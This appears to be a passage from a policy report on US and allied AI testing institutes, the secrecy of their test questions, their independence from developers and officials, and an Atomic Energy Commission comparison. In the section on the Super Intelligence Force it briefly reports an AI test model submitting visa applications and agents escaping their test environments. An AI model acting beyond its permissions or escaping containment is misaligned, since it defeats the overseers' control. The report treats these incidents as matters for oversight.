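Secret test questions are more likely to leak when more institutes hold them. If each of ten institutes has a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. A leak could spoil the test, and leaked tasks about viruses or hacking might also help criminals.

The exercises so far have mostly avoided the danger by using public material. Singapore's institute put the prompts from the language exercise online, so newer models may well have been trained on them, and repeating the exercise would require new ones. Public questions were good enough for learning how to work together, but they would be a poor way to measure whether a new model can help make a weapon.

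Canada's institute has proposed "selective disclosure". In UK AISI's summary, testers should be as open as possible about what they tested and how, but withhold dangerous datasets and working jailbreaks. Other institutes can then judge the design and repeat the procedure with their own questions.

Institutes can also compare results without sharing test questions if they test the same older models. In 2024, CAISI and UK AISI each ran GPT-4o and the previous Claude through their own tasks alongside the new model. If a new model beats both older models by a wide margin on each institute's secret test, both governments have good evidence of an advance, and neither has had to trust the other to keep its questions secure.

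This method has a weakness, because nobody outside an institute would notice a badly written question. The misnamed file in Intercode was discovered because several teams were reading the records of a public benchmark. An institute could invite a few colleagues from abroad to read its secret questions on its premises and take nothing home. There would still be only one copy, though for the most sensitive subjects the visitors would need a security clearance that the host country accepts.

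## Independence from industry, users and political leaders

A foreign colleague who reads an institute's secret test questions can spot a badly written one. The institute's ability to report unwelcome results depends on who funds it, who directs it and what else it wants from the model.

A tester is independent of developers if it neither takes their money nor needs their goodwill. It is independent of industrial policy if its parent ministry has no duty to help the AI industry grow. It is independent of users if its staff do not want to use the model in their work. It is politically independent if no minister or president can change its findings, stop their publication or dismiss its director because of them.

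A body can have one kind of independence and lack the others.

| Body | Developers | Duty to promote industry | Own use of models | Political direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Public money, but needs their consent to test unreleased models | Part of the Commerce Department | Little | Commerce secretary and, informally, the White House |
| NSA | Public money, but needs their consent to test unreleased models | None | Heavy | Defence secretary and president |
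| UK AISI | Public money, but needs their consent to test unreleased models | Its department wants more AI in public services | Little | Ministers |
| EU privacy authority | Public money and power to demand information | None | Little | Protected by law |
| Private firm hired by a developer | Paid by the company it tests | None | Little | Little |

The private firm is the least vulnerable to pressure from ministers, but it is also the most vulnerable to pressure from its customer, who can hire someone else next time. CAISI does not depend on developers' fees, but a company that dislikes its findings can stop giving it access to unreleased models. The privacy authorities have the best legal protection of the bodies in the table, but they leave most of the testing to the developers.

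### The NSA as judge and user

The NSA has no reason to help an AI company sell its products, but it wants to use the models it judges. Under the June order, it sets the secret hacking threshold with the Treasury and CISA, and most commentators think its director decides which models meet it. In Memorandum 11, Trump told the security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", as the Congressional Research Service noted. By August the NSA was experimenting with versions of Mythos to find weaknesses in foreign networks.

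This interest could distort the agency's judgment in more than one way. A low threshold would give it early access to more models, because the government asks for up to 30 days' access to each covered model. If the agency found a model useful for spying, it might also want few people to know how good the model was, or be reluctant to offend the company that supplied it. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done any of this, but there probably wouldn't be any if it had, because the benchmark, the threshold and most of the results are secret.

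The Federation of American Scientists objected in October that the same director has authority over both the standard and the verdict. Even if the NSA's motives are perfect, an error in the benchmark would carry over into every decision based on it. If one of the NSA's tasks contained a misnamed file, like the one the international network found in Intercode, a model might fail for that reason alone, and the NSA would be grading a task it had set itself. The Federation somewhat overstates the concentration of power, since the Treasury and CISA share the work on the threshold, but neither seems likely to overrule the NSA about hacking.

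### An outside assessor

The Federation wants the Defence Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which universities, nonprofits and companies run for the government. Its four candidates are MITRE's national security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure facilities. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

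Agencies with security clearances would still make the final decision. The Federation bases this arrangement on FedRAMP, the American government's programme for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor examines a service's security and officials decide whether to authorise it. Cloud companies usually pay their own assessors, a weakness the Federation's version would avoid.

The proposed assessors would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, each of the 42 centres must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. This relationship is supposed to help the centre keep good staff and learn the agency's needs, so that it can give objective advice. It also gives the centre a reason not to embarrass its sponsor. The Defence Department,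 which includes the NSA, supports all four candidates, and the NSA itself sponsors the computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre with a different sponsor would be a better check, such as one of the Energy Department's weapons laboratories or the separate centre that MITRE runs for NIST.

An extra assessor would also take time and money. The Federation considers the cost manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and buildings. The delay would depend on what the assessor checks. If the NSA judged 12 models a year and an assessor needed ten days to review each verdict, the reviews would add 120 days of waiting in total. Some of that delay would affect power companies and hospitals that want early access to repair their systems. If the assessor checked the benchmark once, before anyone used it, and then reviewed only the three models closest to the threshold,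 the total would fall to 30 days.

Supporters of the present arrangement can answer that hardly anyone else can do the job. The test relies on secret knowledge, few people outside the intelligence agencies have both the skill and the clearance to judge it, and each additional person could leak the questions. The NSA also defends military networks, so it would suffer if it underrated a dangerous model.

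This is a good argument for letting the NSA run the test, but a weaker one for having no reviewer. A few people with clearances could check whether the tasks work, whether the scoring is fair and whether the agency applies the threshold equally to every company, even if they couldn't write the benchmark themselves.

The Federation also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who receive a covered model before its general release. There are currently no public criteria, so an electricity company that the government does not choose cannot tell whether it was unqualified or unknown to the officials in charge. Published criteria would also make it harder for an agency to favour its own contractors.

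Neither proposal would do much to persuade foreigners. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that almost no foreign government would rely on the NSA's approval when choosing an AI system. An assessor that depends on the Pentagon would do little to reassure a government that worries about American spying.

### CAISI's money, directors and reporting line

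CAISI has no spying operations for which it might want a model, but it is short of money and lacks protection from its superiors. Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The $10 million would pay for 40 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, and leave nothing for computers.

An underfunded tester has more reason to accept help from the companies it tests. After the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic promised government testers staff and computing power. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. An institute that needs a developer's help to get its budget has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. But OpenAI may simply want a competent tester, and money from Congress would make CAISI less dependent on companies.

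CAISI has also had little stable leadership. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has served as acting director since then. A director who could lose the job within a week is in a weak position to insist on publishing an awkward result, and an acting director who also runs NIST can give CAISI only part of their time.

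The centre's reporting line has also become unclear. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders should be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change.

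Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

The critics have the better evidence so far. Cairncross was reportedly among the officials behind the June halt to CAISI's publications, and the centre seems to have published no separate assessment of a closed American model since. But the NSA's director must consult Kratsios and Cairncross, and not NIST, before making a final determination. If CAISI's scientists worked for those two officials, their views could therefore be considered before a decision. This might give the scientists more influence inside the government, though the public would learn less from them.

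The arrangement's informality is a problem under either reading. If a written order required CAISI to submit its findings to the White House, Congress could ask to see the order and question whoever signed it. An official who gets a phone call suggesting a delay may have nothing to show anyone. The House committee's bill to write CAISI into law could help if it protected the director and the right to publish, but not if it only confirmed the centre's existence.

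### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force above all these agencies. It is to coordinate the government's work to keep the United States ahead in AI, protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others.

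Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The force had no budget and no authority from Congress when Trump announced it, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

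The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days (until 12 February 2027) to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's council of science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic is notable because the June order did not address loss of control. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

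Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and similar incidents. The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned all companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The force does not test models itself, so it will depend on companies' reports and the agencies' tests.

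The leaders' other jobs create several conflicts of interest. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies that use advanced models. Michael is responsible for the Pentagon's technology and would also receive companies' reports of what had gone wrong. A company that hopes for a defence contract may not want to tell a potential customer about its worst failure. Ferguson is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research group METR over agents that escaped from their test environments, and he was present when the two companies signed Trump's voluntary safety accord. An engineer might reasonably wonder whether a report to the force would reach the FTC's investigators.

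Putting these people in one group has advantages. Clayton could settle a dispute between the NSA and CAISI that neither could settle alone, and Ferguson leads an agency with real legal powers. But the group's mandate covers both maintaining American leadership in AI and protecting the public, and its members may have to choose between the two when a test result threatens a leading American product.

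### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once gave one agency a similar pair of duties. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. The commission also continued to make nuclear weapons. Walker (2000) describes these functions in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* as in many ways inseparable and incompatible.

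The first serious test came in 1956, when a group of electricity companies applied to build an experimental type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's outside experts reported internally that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could operate safely there. In June the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although his agency had not yet decided on the permit. The commission offered the report to a congressional committee only if it stayed confidential, and refused to give it to the governor of Michigan. On 2 August it granted the permit by three votes to one, on the condition that the companies settle the safety questions before operating the reactor.

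Congress then considered splitting the agency. The committee's staff advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for an agency that only regulated. In 1957 Congress instead made the panel of outside experts permanent by law. It also required the commission to publish the panel's reports and hold public hearings on reactor applications, so the commission could still overrule the panel, but not without the public knowing.

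The commission still hid other bad news. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested an emergency cooling system on a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break that had caused the leak, without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was a warning rather than proof of a fault. The commission tried to keep the result from the public and even from the congressional committee. At the time, it was asking President Nixon to support a new type of reactor and had been diverting money from safety research to develop it.

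Walker does not think the commission ignored safety, because its early rules reflected the best scientific advice available and it openly admitted that accidents were possible. But its officials treated the growth of the industry as the more immediate need, and they eventually lost the public's trust because of the secrecy. By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted different agencies to promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the regulation. The law that divided the old commission dates from 11 October 1974, and its two successors began on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Besides safety, the Senate Committee on Government Operations wanted to bring the government's scattered energy research together.

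Some of the conditions that made the old commission a poor regulator exist again. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American business, and the Super Intelligence Force has to keep the country ahead. Fear of a foreign rival has also returned. In 1953 one of the commission's members warned of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union, and American officials now talk about China in much the same way.

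The atomic commission could grant or refuse permits, so its wish to promote the industry could lead directly to a bad decision. CAISI does not issue permits, and the main danger is that a superior will delay or soften its reports. The hidden cooling tests therefore resemble CAISI's situation more closely than the Detroit reactor does.

Electricity companies doubted that reactors would soon make a profit, so the Atomic Energy Commission offered them subsidised research and free use of nuclear fuel, and worried that strict rules would scare them off. AI companies are building advanced models without such encouragement, and some of their leaders have asked for a slower pace. But the American government needs access to their unreleased models. As long as that access is voluntary, government testers have a reason to be lenient that the commission did not have, because it had the power to license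 reactors.

The case is less informative about the NSA, whose conflict of interest comes from wanting to use the models it judges, not from promoting an industry. The 1974 law also separated the regulator from the people who made nuclear weapons, but they had little interest in using power companies' reactors, so their conflict was less direct.

The shortage of experts is the most awkward similarity. Defenders of the NSA's role argue, much as the committee's staff did in 1957, that there are too few experts to staff a second agency, and this may be just as true for now. Congress took another 17 years to split the commission, and AI models change in months. In the meantime, Congress could borrow from the reforms of 1957 by giving outside assessors a legal basis and requiring the NSA to publish an unclassified notice whenever it overruled them. This would need far fewer specialists than a second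 agency.

Separating safety testing from industry promotion would not protect a tester from every kind of pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no duty to promote nuclear power, but the president appoints its members, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.
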